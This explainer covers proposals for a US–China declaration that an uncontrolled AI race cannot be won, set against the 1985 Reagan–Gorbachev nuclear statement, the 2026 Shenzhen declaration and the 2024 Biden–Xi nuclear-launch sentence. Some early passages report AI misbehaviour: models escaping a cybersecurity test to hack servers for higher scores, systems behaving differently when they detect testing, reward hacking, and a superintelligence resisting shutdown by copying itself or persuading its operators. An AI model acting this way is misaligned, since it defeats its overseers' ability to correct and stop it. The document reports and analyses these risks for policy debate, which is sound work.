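# Proposals for a joint US–China declaration that an uncontrolled AI race cannot be won

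## What would the declaration say?

A joint US–China declaration on uncontrolled AI is a proposed statement in which the presidents of the two countries would say, in the same words, that neither can win a race to build AI systems that humans do not control. The model is a joint declaration on nuclear war that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev made in Geneva on 21 November 1985. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, they declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The AI version would say roughly that an uncontrolled AI race cannot be won and must never be run. No official draft exists, and the people who want the American and Chinese leaders to speak on the subject ask for several different things, some much weaker than that sentence.

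### The terms

An AI race is a competition to develop more capable AI first. According to *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025), American technology executives and their supporters in government say that a "super" intelligence will change everything at some unknown moment, and that whoever has it will dominate the world. The race is uncontrolled when competitors make AI more capable faster than anyone learns to keep it under human control.

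Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Alignment is the work of getting a system to pursue what its makers intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, and can do harm without malice. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that such a system might use up resources that people need.

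Superintelligence is AI that far outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task. Rendall and his co-authors rank it above artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. A superintelligence might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

That last term is now ambiguous. Since September 2026 the White House has used "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind, while researchers keep the older, narrower meaning. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Donald Trump prefers the term because the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake". An American document about "SI incidents" may therefore concern ordinary software.

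### Why nobody would win

The no-winner claim has three steps:

1. The most capable AI systems may not be controllable.
2. Whoever builds such a system first does not then command it.
3. Being first therefore brings no advantage.

Doubts about control start with how developers train AI. Developers reward a system for behaving as they want, but the reward only approximates what they want, and Rendall and colleagues note that capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Training also shapes what a system does while leaving developers largely unsure why it does it. Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour in training and then lead to different behaviour in use. Testing is of limited help because the most advanced systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them and sometimes adjust what they do.

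Some of this has already happened. In the summer of 2026, experimental models broke out of a closed cybersecurity test and hacked into other companies' servers, apparently to improve their scores. The Jakarta Post's *Donald Trump and Xi Jinping should align on AI* (2026) treats this as the behaviour of "an actor, not an instrument". The episode is good evidence that current systems will break rules in pursuit of a goal, but weaker evidence that nobody could stop them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies whose models were involved in such incidents, paused training, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed, according to *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank.

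Expert opinion supports little more than the word "may". Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which forty per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar, who concluded the same year that extreme confidence was hard to justify either way.

Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy to object to the next step on the grounds that the builder can always switch a superintelligence off. Being switched off would thwart almost any aim the system might have, so it would have a strong incentive to prevent this, for instance by spreading copies of itself through the internet or persuading its operators to leave it running. The argument applies whichever country owns the data centre.

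If the argument holds, the country that finishes first gains nothing. Rendall and colleagues end with a scenario in which "AI itself wins the race, and all humanity loses". Jason Hausenloy, an independent AI safety researcher, had made the same point to an American political audience a year earlier. He wrote in RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (2025) that the winner of an uncontrolled race might be neither China nor America "but the AI systems themselves".

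The claim that AI "may not be controllable" does not establish that the race "cannot be won". If the chance of losing control were one in five, racing would be a terrible gamble, but one that could pay off, and a government that feared its rival more than it feared losing control might take it. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from the strategists Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to lag behind.

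The word "uncontrolled" narrows that gap considerably. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing itself makes failure more likely, because it leaves less time for alignment work, draws people and money away from safety research and makes it harder for the two countries to cooperate on that research. The no-winner claim is about a race run in that way, and is consistent with the view that a country which arrived first with a system it controlled would have won something, perhaps a great deal.

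The no-winner claim does not cover everything that might be wrong with racing. Rendall and colleagues list two other dangers. The United States could lose to China, which presupposes a winner, or the contest could provoke a war. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise call a race to superintelligence "self-defeating", citing preventive attack by a rival and the rise of dictators at home as well as loss of control. *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary for a wider public, urges the two countries to recognise a shared interest in avoiding the race. A government could accept that conclusion because it feared war, without believing that the race cannot be won.

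### Two races

One can also argue that ordinary AI competition has no winner. The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an April 2026 opinion piece, argues that AI is a continuous technology with no single threshold that gives one side a decisive advantage. It estimates that the American lead over China in frontier models has shrunk from more than a year to two or three months, and argues that the economic gains come from spreading AI through industry rather than from inventing the best model. This argument does not depend on any risk of losing control of AI systems.

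The proposals for a declaration do not need that argument and mostly assume the opposite, that ordinary competition has real stakes and will continue. Their supporters rely on a distinction that Mark Beall, a former AI policy official, drew in testimony to Congress in 2025. According to Hausenloy, Beall described two AI races, one in regular AI applications and one to superintelligence. Hausenloy wants the United States to compete vigorously in applications, from drug discovery to drone warfare, and to make sure that nobody builds superintelligence. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, takes a compatible view in Sullivan (2026), *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*. He argues that the two countries will keep competing for the lead, and that they must talk about the risks because the competition is so intense.

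Shortly before the two governments were due to hold AI talks in September 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster China Central Television published a post calling for a similar distinction, between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress recommended basing the talks on that distinction, starting with a narrow definition of the threat.

The hard part is separating the race to build AI applications from the race to superintelligence, because they share many tools. AI coding agents, for example, are a commercial product, and Rendall and colleagues observe that these agents already play a crucial part in building new AI systems. A company that does well in applications may therefore be moving towards superintelligence whether or not it means to.

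The new White House vocabulary adds a difficulty, because if "super intelligence" means all AI, an American text declaring that nobody can win a super intelligence race appears to give up the whole competition, including chips and chatbots. No American president is likely to sign that. A workable declaration would have to describe the systems it means (those that people cannot direct, correct or stop) instead of relying on the term "super intelligence".

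### Three statements that sound alike

Leaders and commentators say at least three things about control, and news reports often run them together.

"Humans must stay in control" is a rule of conduct. Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed it for one case in November 2024, when, in Sullivan's quotation, they upheld "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Xi stated it much more broadly at the White House on 24 September 2026, where, according to DNA India's *Will US, China Agree To Slow Down AI?*, he said that the development of AI should be "always under human control". A government can follow this rule and still race as fast as possible if it expects to keep control of what it builds. The military version covers only the handing over of decisions, not the escape of a system from its makers, so an army could keep an officer in charge of every launch while a laboratory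 in the same country lost control of a model.

The statement "loss of control is a shared danger" describes who would be harmed. The Bletchley Declaration, which 29 governments including the United States and China signed in 2023, contains a milder version, that many AI risks are "inherently international in nature" (quoted in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, 2024). Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more specific. It counts loss of control over advanced systems among the challenges that both countries face, and suggests that they see each other as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. The Center for American Progress wanted Trump and Xi to issue a joint statement affirming their concern about misalignment and loss of control and committing them to dialogue. *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*,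 from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), bases the prospect of cooperation on a "shared instinct for self-preservation". But two governments can agree that a runaway system would hurt them both and each still think it worth trying to develop advanced AI first.

"The race cannot be won" is a claim about the prize. *Guardrails for the machine age*, an editorial in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard addressed to the two leaders before their September summit, came close to making it when it called an uncontrolled AI race "a zero-sum illusion that guarantees negative-sum catastrophe". The evidence for step one does not support a claim that strong. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark more bluntly, saying "An AGI race is a suicide race".

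According to the same article, Trump told a reporter on 13 September 2026, "Whoever wins AI wins." Of the three claims, only the no-winner claim contradicts this. He could sign a declaration that supports human control, and even one that acknowledges a shared danger, without contradicting himself. A headline saying that the two presidents agree about controlling AI is therefore not evidence that either has accepted the no-winner claim.

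### What kind of text

The declaration's form matters almost as much as its wording. In a joint declaration, two or more leaders issue a single text, which is normally not legally binding. A readout is one government's account of a meeting, and the other government may publish a different one.

After the September 2026 summit, the US and China described the same dialogue in separate statements. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due "by November 2026", while China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange "in November 2026". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints both passages, which otherwise match almost clause for clause. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House also said the leaders had agreed to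 use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese passage uses "AI" throughout. A joint text would have required the two sides to agree on a term before publishing.

A political commitment is a promise between governments that creates expectations but no duty under international law. It can appear in any kind of document. A joint declaration can contain such a promise or merely record a belief. In the 1985 sentence, "cannot be won" is a belief, while "must never be fought" is closer to a promise. The Biden–Xi affirmation of 2024 was also political. Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* (2024) noted within days that the affirmation was not binding and might never lead to a formal agreement.

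A treaty does create legal duties, and several writers want one. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes one that would restrict AI development only if threats such as loss of control came too close. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* asks Trump and Xi for a treaty to end reckless competition. The Standard's editorial uses language similar to a declaration's but calls for a "binding bilateral accord". The Center for American Progress told readers not to expect a treaty from the September talks.

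An official's spoken word ranks below all of these. On 19 November 2026, in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin repeated the 1985 nuclear sentence in a joint statement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that during the same visit Trump and Xi agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it will work. As of early December 2026, no joint US–China text making the no-winner claim is known.

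## What did Reagan and Gorbachev declare in 1985, and what followed?

Reagan, then the American president, and Gorbachev, who had led the Soviet Union for eight months, met in Geneva from 19 to 21 November 1985. On the last morning they issued a long joint statement, and the sentence about nuclear war is one line of it. Its other subjects include arms talks, chemical weapons, air safety, Russian lessons and cancer research. The Gorbachev Foundation's *35 Years Ago Mikhail Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan Met in Geneva* (2020) says the two countries' leaders had not held a summit for six years, and calls the statement an important milestone on the way to ending the Cold War. Two major nuclear arms treaties followed within six years, but it is much less clear that the statement played a large part in producing them.

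### The words of the statement

In the three-sentence security section of the Reagan Library's (1985) text, the two sides agree that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", stress the importance of preventing any war between them, "whether nuclear or conventional", and say they "will not seek to achieve military superiority".

The famous sentence required very little of either government. It concerns the use of nuclear weapons, so neither side had to give any up, stop building them or change a war plan. It is also compatible with nuclear deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening to retaliate. A government that keeps weapons for that purpose already believes that a nuclear war would be a disaster. The United States still reserved the right to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet army attacked Western Europe.

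The sentence about conventional war restricted the Soviet Union more, since it had the larger army in Europe. Without that sentence, readers could have concluded that the one about nuclear war made a conventional invasion safer, because the side with more tanks has less to fear if nobody may fight a nuclear war.

The superiority clause went furthest because it covered what the two countries built as well as what they used. In 1985 the American programme that most obviously raised the question of superiority was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a missile-defence project Reagan had announced two years earlier. Soviet leaders feared that a country with a working missile defence could strike first and survive the retaliation. American officials worried that the Soviet Union's heavy land-based missiles could destroy American missiles in their silos. The clause settled neither dispute, because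 it didn't define superiority, give any numbers or set out a procedure for complaints. Each government could therefore describe its own programme as defence or as catching up.

A declaration against an AI race would resemble this clause more than the famous sentence, since a race is about building.

Later in the statement, the leaders agreed to speed up their negotiations on nuclear and space arms. They called for early progress, in particular on a 50 per cent reduction in nuclear arms, "appropriately applied", and an interim agreement on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), the missiles that could reach targets across Europe but not across an ocean. They promised to use the negotiations to agree on ways of verifying compliance. They also asked experts to study centres for reducing nuclear risk, agreed that their foreign ministers would meet regularly and invited each other to visit.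 They acknowledged that "serious differences remain". Reagan described the outcome modestly that morning, saying in remarks published by the Reagan Library that the two sides had reached "some useful interim results".

The famous sentence has a slightly different meaning in Russian. The Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, endorsed it after the summit. In the translation held by DTIC, the Pentagon's technical archive, the members welcomed an understanding that a nuclear war can have no winners and "must never be unleashed". To unleash a war is to start it, so the Russian version does not rule out retaliation. The English version, "must never be fought", would rule it out if read strictly, but few people read it that way because deterrence depends on the threat to fire back. Moscow has kept its wording, and the same phrase appears in the Russian text of the 2026 Shenzhen declaration, as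 printed in Interfax's *Декларация глав России, Китая и США* (2026). Anyone drafting a text on AI in English and Chinese would have to check for similar differences in meaning.

### How the sentence got into the text

The words were Reagan's. HeadTopics' *Trump, Xi y Putin reafirman que la guerra nuclear no puede ganarse* traces them to a 1982 address, and the reporter Tom Ozimek to the 1984 State of the Union. Reagan used the sentence in both speeches. The first was a radio address on 17 April 1982, when a large protest movement was demanding a freeze on nuclear weapons. The second was to Congress on 25 January 1984, in a passage addressed to the Soviet people. His administration was building up American nuclear forces throughout this period, so his belief that nobody can win a nuclear war clearly did not stop him from competing in nuclear weapons.

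It is harder to establish how the sentence passed from the speeches into a joint text. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, part of the State Department's published record, gives the outline. When the final formal session ended on the afternoon of 20 November, the text for the next morning was still unfinished. The Reagans hosted the Gorbachevs for dinner that evening. Afterwards, Gorbachev remarked that he did not completely understand all the remaining differences, but that he had told his people to iron them out. Reagan said that earlier summits had not achieved very much, and suggested that the two of them say "To hell with the past" and do it their own way. Gorbachev agreed.

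Rozanne Ridgway, an American assistant secretary of state, and Aleksandr Bessmertnykh of the Soviet foreign ministry then negotiated through the night. They finished at about six in the morning, according to Secretary of State George Shultz's memoir.

The department's historians found no formal memorandum of that negotiation, and in their note they name nobody as having proposed or resisted the sentence. Any account of a fight over it therefore has to rest on what the participants remembered later. Both sides could accept it, probably because American officials could hardly treat their own president's line as a concession, and Gorbachev could return home with an understanding that the Supreme Soviet later called "extremely important".

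### From Reykjavik to START

Eleven months later, on 11 and 12 October 1986, Reagan and Gorbachev met in Reykjavik and discussed far deeper cuts than those in the Geneva text. According to the Common Dreams opinion piece *We Need Reykjavik 2.0 to End the Nuclear Threat*, Reagan proposed eliminating all ballistic missiles, Gorbachev countered by proposing to eliminate all nuclear weapons, and Reagan and Shultz agreed.

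The deal then collapsed over SDI. Gorbachev wanted to confine testing to the laboratory for ten years, and Reagan refused. The piece blames Reagan, though one could also blame Gorbachev for making the whole deal depend on a system that did not yet exist. In effect the two men were arguing about military superiority, and their promise not to seek it included no way to settle such a dispute.

In February 1987 Gorbachev dropped his condition and agreed to deal with intermediate-range missiles separately from SDI, which made an INF agreement possible. He and Reagan signed the INF Treaty in Washington on 8 December 1987. It eliminated all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, as Mint notes. By mid-1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty, and each had sent inspectors to watch the other do so.

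The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or START I, took longer. Gorbachev signed it with Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, on 31 July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads, counted by the treaty's rules, on 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers.

The world total of nuclear warheads peaked in 1986, the year after the Geneva statement. The Straits Times' *The US-China deal the world actually needs* (2026) puts that peak at more than 70,000 and the present total at roughly 12,000. The United States had about 23,000 warheads in 1985 by its government's later count, and outside estimates of the Soviet stockpile are close to 40,000. For January 2026, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates 5,042 American warheads and 5,420 Russian ones. Both figures include retired weapons awaiting dismantlement, as AMAC's *Trump,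 Xi, Putin Hold First Nuclear Summit Amid Global Tensions* (2026) notes. Even counting those weapons, each arsenal has shrunk by more than three quarters since 1985.

The two treaties account for only part of this decline. The INF Treaty required the destruction of missiles but let each side keep the nuclear charges they carried. START I limited deployed long-range weapons but not total stockpiles. In the autumn of 1991, Bush and Gorbachev announced parallel withdrawals without a treaty, and thousands of short-range weapons then went out of service.

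### Did the statement help to cause the treaties?

Mint gives a common account, in which the 1985 declaration helped create the diplomatic conditions for both treaties. There is some truth in this, since the treaties correspond to the two ideas the leaders singled out in Geneva, the interim INF agreement and the 50 per cent cuts. The leaders also promised more meetings and held them, in Reykjavik, Washington and Moscow. The declaration probably made it easier for officials to keep talking, if a joint statement can do that.

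The timing weakens any larger claim about the declaration's effect. The negotiations that the leaders promised to accelerate went back to a US–Soviet agreement of 8 January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took office. Both governments had also made proposals shortly before the summit, and the Geneva text refers to them. So the statement described a process that was already under way. The leaders had endorsed the same sentence before they met in Reykjavik, where they failed to reach agreement, and in Washington, where they succeeded. The important change between those two meetings was Gorbachev's position on SDI.

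Scholars disagree about why he changed it and why Soviet policy changed at all. Archie Brown, a British specialist in Soviet politics, gives most of the credit to Gorbachev. In *The Human Factor* (2020), he argues that no other member of the Soviet leadership in 1985 would have followed the same course.

In *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), the American political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the Soviet economy was falling so far behind that continued competition became too expensive. Their explanation is largely compatible with Brown's. Economic decline explains very well why Moscow wanted relief, but less well why it chose deep cuts and foreign inspectors when it could have continued competing on a smaller budget.

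Reagan's own views are another possible explanation. Beth Fischer argues in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997) that he turned towards dialogue with Moscow in January 1984, more than a year before Gorbachev came to power. He used the sentence in his State of the Union speech that month, and it may have reflected what he already wanted. But he had also used it in 1982, and anyone predicting American policy from it alone would have been wrong for well over a year, until the turn Fischer describes.

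Verification is another plausible reason a treaty followed. Soviet governments had resisted foreign inspectors on their territory for decades, and Gorbachev's willingness to accept them made it possible to draft a treaty that the US Senate would approve. The Geneva statement promised that negotiators would agree on effective verification measures, but it left open what those measures would be, which was the difficult part. The statement's famous sentence required no action that inspectors could check.

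All of these explanations would hold even if Reagan and Gorbachev had never declared that a nuclear war cannot be won. Two leaders willing to sign the INF Treaty would hardly have refused to say this, but saying it committed them to little, and many leaders have since said it without signing a treaty. The statement was probably mainly a sign that both men had decided to negotiate, with a modest effect of its own through the meetings and expert groups it set up.

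A rarely quoted part of the Geneva statement called for experts to study nuclear risk reduction centres. Their work produced a 1987 agreement to build the centres, which still operate around the clock, according to *From declaration to feasibility* (2026), an analysis from the European think tank ECFR. On 11 September 2001, Washington used them to reassure the Kremlin that American forces on alert were not preparing to attack Russia.

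### Later reaffirmations

Reagan and Gorbachev repeated the sentence at their next two full summits. They issued a joint statement in Washington on 10 December 1987, two days after signing the INF Treaty, and the Los Angeles Times' *Bilateral Post-Summit Statement* used the sentence as the headline for the text. In the United Nations' *Letter dated 21 December 1987 from the Permanent Representatives* (1987), the two governments asked the secretary-general to circulate the statement as an official document, as they had done with the Geneva statement. Circulation publicized both statements but gave them no legal force. In Moscow in 1988, the leaders called the sentence their "solemn conviction", according to the version reproduced by Alpha History, a teaching site.

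Later leaders repeated the sentence in worse times. Biden and Putin reaffirmed it in Geneva on 16 June 2021 and opened a dialogue on strategic stability, meaning the conditions under which neither side has a reason to strike first. Groups of former officials had meanwhile been pressing for a wider commitment. In NTI's *Leadership Groups Call on China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom*, they urged the leaders of the five permanent members of the Security Council to affirm this "simple and powerful formula" together.

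The five did so on 3 January 2022. In their statement, which TASS's *Совместное заявление лидеров стран ядерной "пятерки" о недопущении войны* prints in full, they also undertook to keep looking for ways to prevent an arms race that would benefit nobody and threaten everybody. This matters for AI because Washington and Beijing have already endorsed, in one text, the claim that a nuclear arms race has no winner. The statement does not seem to have slowed anyone down. According to Eurasia Review's *Shenzhen Gave The Arms Race Its First Brake Since New START* (2026), China has added about 100 warheads a year since 2023.

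Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, just over seven weeks after the five-power statement. The invasion did not violate the statement's sentence about nuclear war, since Russia attacked a country without nuclear weapons and did so with conventional forces. But the five powers had also affirmed that nuclear weapons should serve defence, deter aggression and prevent war. Three days into the invasion, Putin put his nuclear forces on special alert, a signal to outside powers not to interfere. The January statement did not visibly restrain him. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in the war, which is consistent with the sentence, but fear of the consequences would explain that equally well.

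Russia and China repeated the sentence in March 2023. TV3's *Rusija ir Kinija paskelbė bendrą deklaraciją, kurioje kritikuoja JAV ir NATO* reports that the same declaration called on the United States to stop undermining strategic stability to secure a one-sided military advantage. The two partners were accusing a third country of seeking the superiority that the rivals of 1985 had each promised not to seek.

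### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump, Xi and Putin issued the most recent version after their first formal three-way meeting. The official English text appears in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). Its four numbered points cover reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum, the immunity of state officials from international courts and, last, the nuclear statement. The White House and the Russian and Chinese foreign ministries each published a version, and Ozimek found that the main difference was the order of the leaders and countries. It is therefore a fully joint declaration, unlike the separate American and Chinese readouts on AI two months earlier.

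The nuclear point is two sentences long and has little substance compared with the earlier texts. The leaders reaffirm the 1985 sentence word for word and promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation.

| | Geneva, 1985 | Five powers, 2022 | Shenzhen, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can win a nuclear war | Yes | Yes | Reaffirmed |
| Other wars | Prevent any US–Soviet war, including a conventional one | Avoid war between nuclear-weapon states | Nothing specific |
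| Competition in arms | Neither side will seek military superiority | An arms race would benefit nobody | Nothing |
| Reductions | 50 per cent principle and an interim INF agreement | General commitment to disarmament talks | Nothing |
| Verification | Negotiators will agree on effective measures | Only within a general disarmament goal | Nothing |
| Next step | Accelerate existing negotiations; leaders to meet again | Continue diplomacy and dialogue | Dialogue on nuclear risks, with no date |

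The declaration's omissions attracted as much comment as its contents. The leaders did not mention Russia's war in Ukraine or Trump's conflict with Iran, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*. They also did not mention negotiations on a three-way treaty to reduce nuclear arms, which Trump has wanted since his first term. China has consistently refused such talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries.

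They also left out AI, as Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026) reports. Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit* lists AI among the subjects on which the leaders pledged closer cooperation, but the declaration contains no such pledge. Trump did discuss AI with Xi on the same trip and told NBC that they had agreed guardrails were good. But the joint declaration repeats the sentence that serves as the model for an AI declaration without connecting it to AI.

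At his news conference, Putin acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, which is true of any political commitment. He also said he would rather have some understandings between Moscow and Washington than none, even if they proved hard to carry out, according to Profil's *Путин подвел итоги встречи с Трампом и Си Цзиньпином*.

Arms-control specialists responded coolly to the text. Daryl Kimball, head of the US-based Arms Control Association, told reporters the reaffirmation was "positive", but added, "We need much more than rhetoric. We need action on disarmament diplomacy."

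According to HeadTopics, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace considers the declaration better than nothing but thinks it reflects the three governments' differences more than their shared interests. He adds that governments can reduce the risk of an accidental war while continuing to build weapons, so a dialogue about risk need not restrain the arms race. He also says the leaders avoided the question of using nuclear threats to coerce other countries, a significant omission given the war in Ukraine.

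Zhao's point about the arms race fits what the United States, Russia and China are doing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. All three are upgrading and expanding their arsenals, according to The Straits Times' *Why the world faces a new nuclear arms race*. SIPRI estimates that China has 620 warheads, and the Pentagon's 2025 assessment projects 1,000 by the end of the decade. At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons.

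The case for the declaration depends on what one compares it with. The Eurasia Review article compares it with February 2026, when New START had just expired and the three governments had never met as a group. By that standard, a dialogue that includes China is progress, even without a date. The case looks weaker when compared with 1985, because the leaders in Geneva added their sentence to negotiations that already had proposals, numbers and negotiators, and there were no such negotiations for the declaration to join in Shenzhen.

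ECFR suggests some modest results that the promised dialogue could produce. The United States, Russia and China could agree to notify one another before missile launches, as Russia already does with each of the other two. China could set up its own nuclear risk reduction centre. More ambitiously, all three could voluntarily keep to New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, which the arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis thinks China is unlikely to exceed anyway. The Eurasia Review article is enthusiastic, but its verdict depends partly on an early test, whether any negotiators are named at the G20 summit in Miami in December 2026.

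## What did Biden and Xi agree about nuclear launch in 2024?

The first limit on AI that an American and a Chinese president stated together concerned nuclear weapons. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, on the sidelines of a summit of Pacific economies and two months before Biden left office. According to the readout that the White House (2024) published that day, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The whole agreement is that one sentence, which appears in a paragraph about AI but does not mention AI, and it includes no definitions, dates or next steps.

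### Two readouts with nearly the same sentence

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) differs from the American readout by only one verb in the English sentence on nuclear launch. It says the two presidents "stressed" the need for human control, where the White House says they affirmed it. Officials almost certainly agreed on the wording in advance. But Biden and Xi signed nothing, and the two governments issued no common document, so Sullivan's 2026 description of the result as a "joint statement" somewhat overstates it.

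The wording varies slightly between languages and outlets. In the Chinese-language text that Han and Yang (2024) reported for the state news agency Xinhua, the leaders hold that humans "should" keep control of the decision. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), written for foreign readers, states explicitly that humans would have control "instead of AI", which the official sentence only implies.

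The two readouts differed more in the neighbouring sentences. In the American readout, the leaders also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and stressed that military AI called for prudence. The first Chinese readout omitted these points and kept only the need for international cooperation and for promoting "AI for good for all". But by midday in Beijing, a spokesperson for the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs had published a longer account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which restored all the missing points and used the verb "affirmed". The omission therefore looks more like an editing choice than a sign of disagreement.

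The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the nuclear line was the last sentence in the main body of China's readout and suggested that this might reflect reluctance. The placement is weak evidence of that, because the readout begins with a long account of Xi's remarks and leaves everything the two presidents agreed on until the end.

### What "the decision" covers

A decision to use nuclear weapons comes near the end of a chain of events. Satellites and radars detect something, people and software judge whether it is an attack, staff officers draw up possible responses, a leader chooses one, and crews carry out the order. The Lima sentence applies to the leader's choice and, read narrowly, to no other step.

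The nuclear powers are most interested in using AI in the earlier steps. According to *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024), which compares the positions of the five permanent members of the Security Council, all five see value in AI for detecting threats early and supporting decisions. All five also agree with keeping a human "in the loop", though it is unclear how far they mean the same thing. Under the Pentagon's fairly strict 2012 definition, a human is in the loop if the weapon cannot engage a target until an operator has selected and authorised it. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but does not have to approve its actions.

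Early warning and advice can largely determine what a leader decides. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, warns that commanders under pressure may receive menus of responses generated by an algorithm, and that people under stress tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own judgement. Suppose a president has a few minutes to act, and software reports with high confidence that missiles are on their way. The president still makes the decision, which satisfies the Lima sentence even if the software is wrong.

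The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* urges governments to examine non-nuclear sensors and intelligence networks as well as nuclear forces, because these networks and sensors also shape what leaders believe is happening. One of its examples is Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses computer vision to analyse surveillance imagery. An error in that analysis could reach a president as fact, even though it arose several steps away from any nuclear system.

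The sentence also doesn't specify which human must make the decision, so a leader could authorise a general to launch without breaching it. A leader might also try to decide in advance by switching on a system that fires when certain conditions are met. The Soviet Union built something close to this, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", which could reportedly launch missiles if the country's leaders had been killed (historians usually describe a duty crew as taking the final step). Russia was not a party to the Lima agreement, but governments could disagree about whether a similar system complied with it. One could argue that whoever switched the system on had made the decision, and another that the sentence was meant to prevent exactly this.

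How much the Lima agreement covers depends on what a government counts as part of the decision to use nuclear weapons. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) finds broad agreement that humans should keep control, but notes that states have yet to define which actions this includes. Some commentators describe the Lima agreement more broadly than either government's readout does. Camp and Bachman's *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), a paper from the American nuclear laboratory Sandia, describes it as limiting AI in "nuclear command and control", which normally also includes warning and communications.

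### From the Western pledges to Geneva

The United States had already made a broader promise in August 2022, in a joint paper with Britain and France for a conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The three governments undertook to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action "critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* includes this text and a pledge Britain made two months earlier to keep its weapons under human political control at all times. "Informing" includes warning and advice, and "executing" includes what happens after the order, so the 2022 promise covers much of what the Lima agreement leaves out.

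In June 2023, Sullivan said that Washington would seek a global accord on the subject, according to the Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, that November, rumours spread of a US–China deal to keep AI out of various weapons, including nuclear warheads, according to The Washington Times (2024). At the meeting, the two leaders agreed only that their governments would hold talks about AI risk.

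Those talks, held in Geneva on 14 May 2024, were the first formal talks between the two governments on AI. American officials said beforehand that they wanted to exchange views and sought no particular deliverables. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" but added that the American side had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. In the Chinese account, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, China protested against American restrictions on its AI industry and called for the United Nations to lead on AI governance. Neither government mentioned nuclear weapons in its account.

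Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, blames mismatched expectations. In his account, the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The delegation lists partly support him. A foreign ministry official led the Chinese side, but his team also included people from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. Sullivan concedes that the meeting produced no significant results, but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

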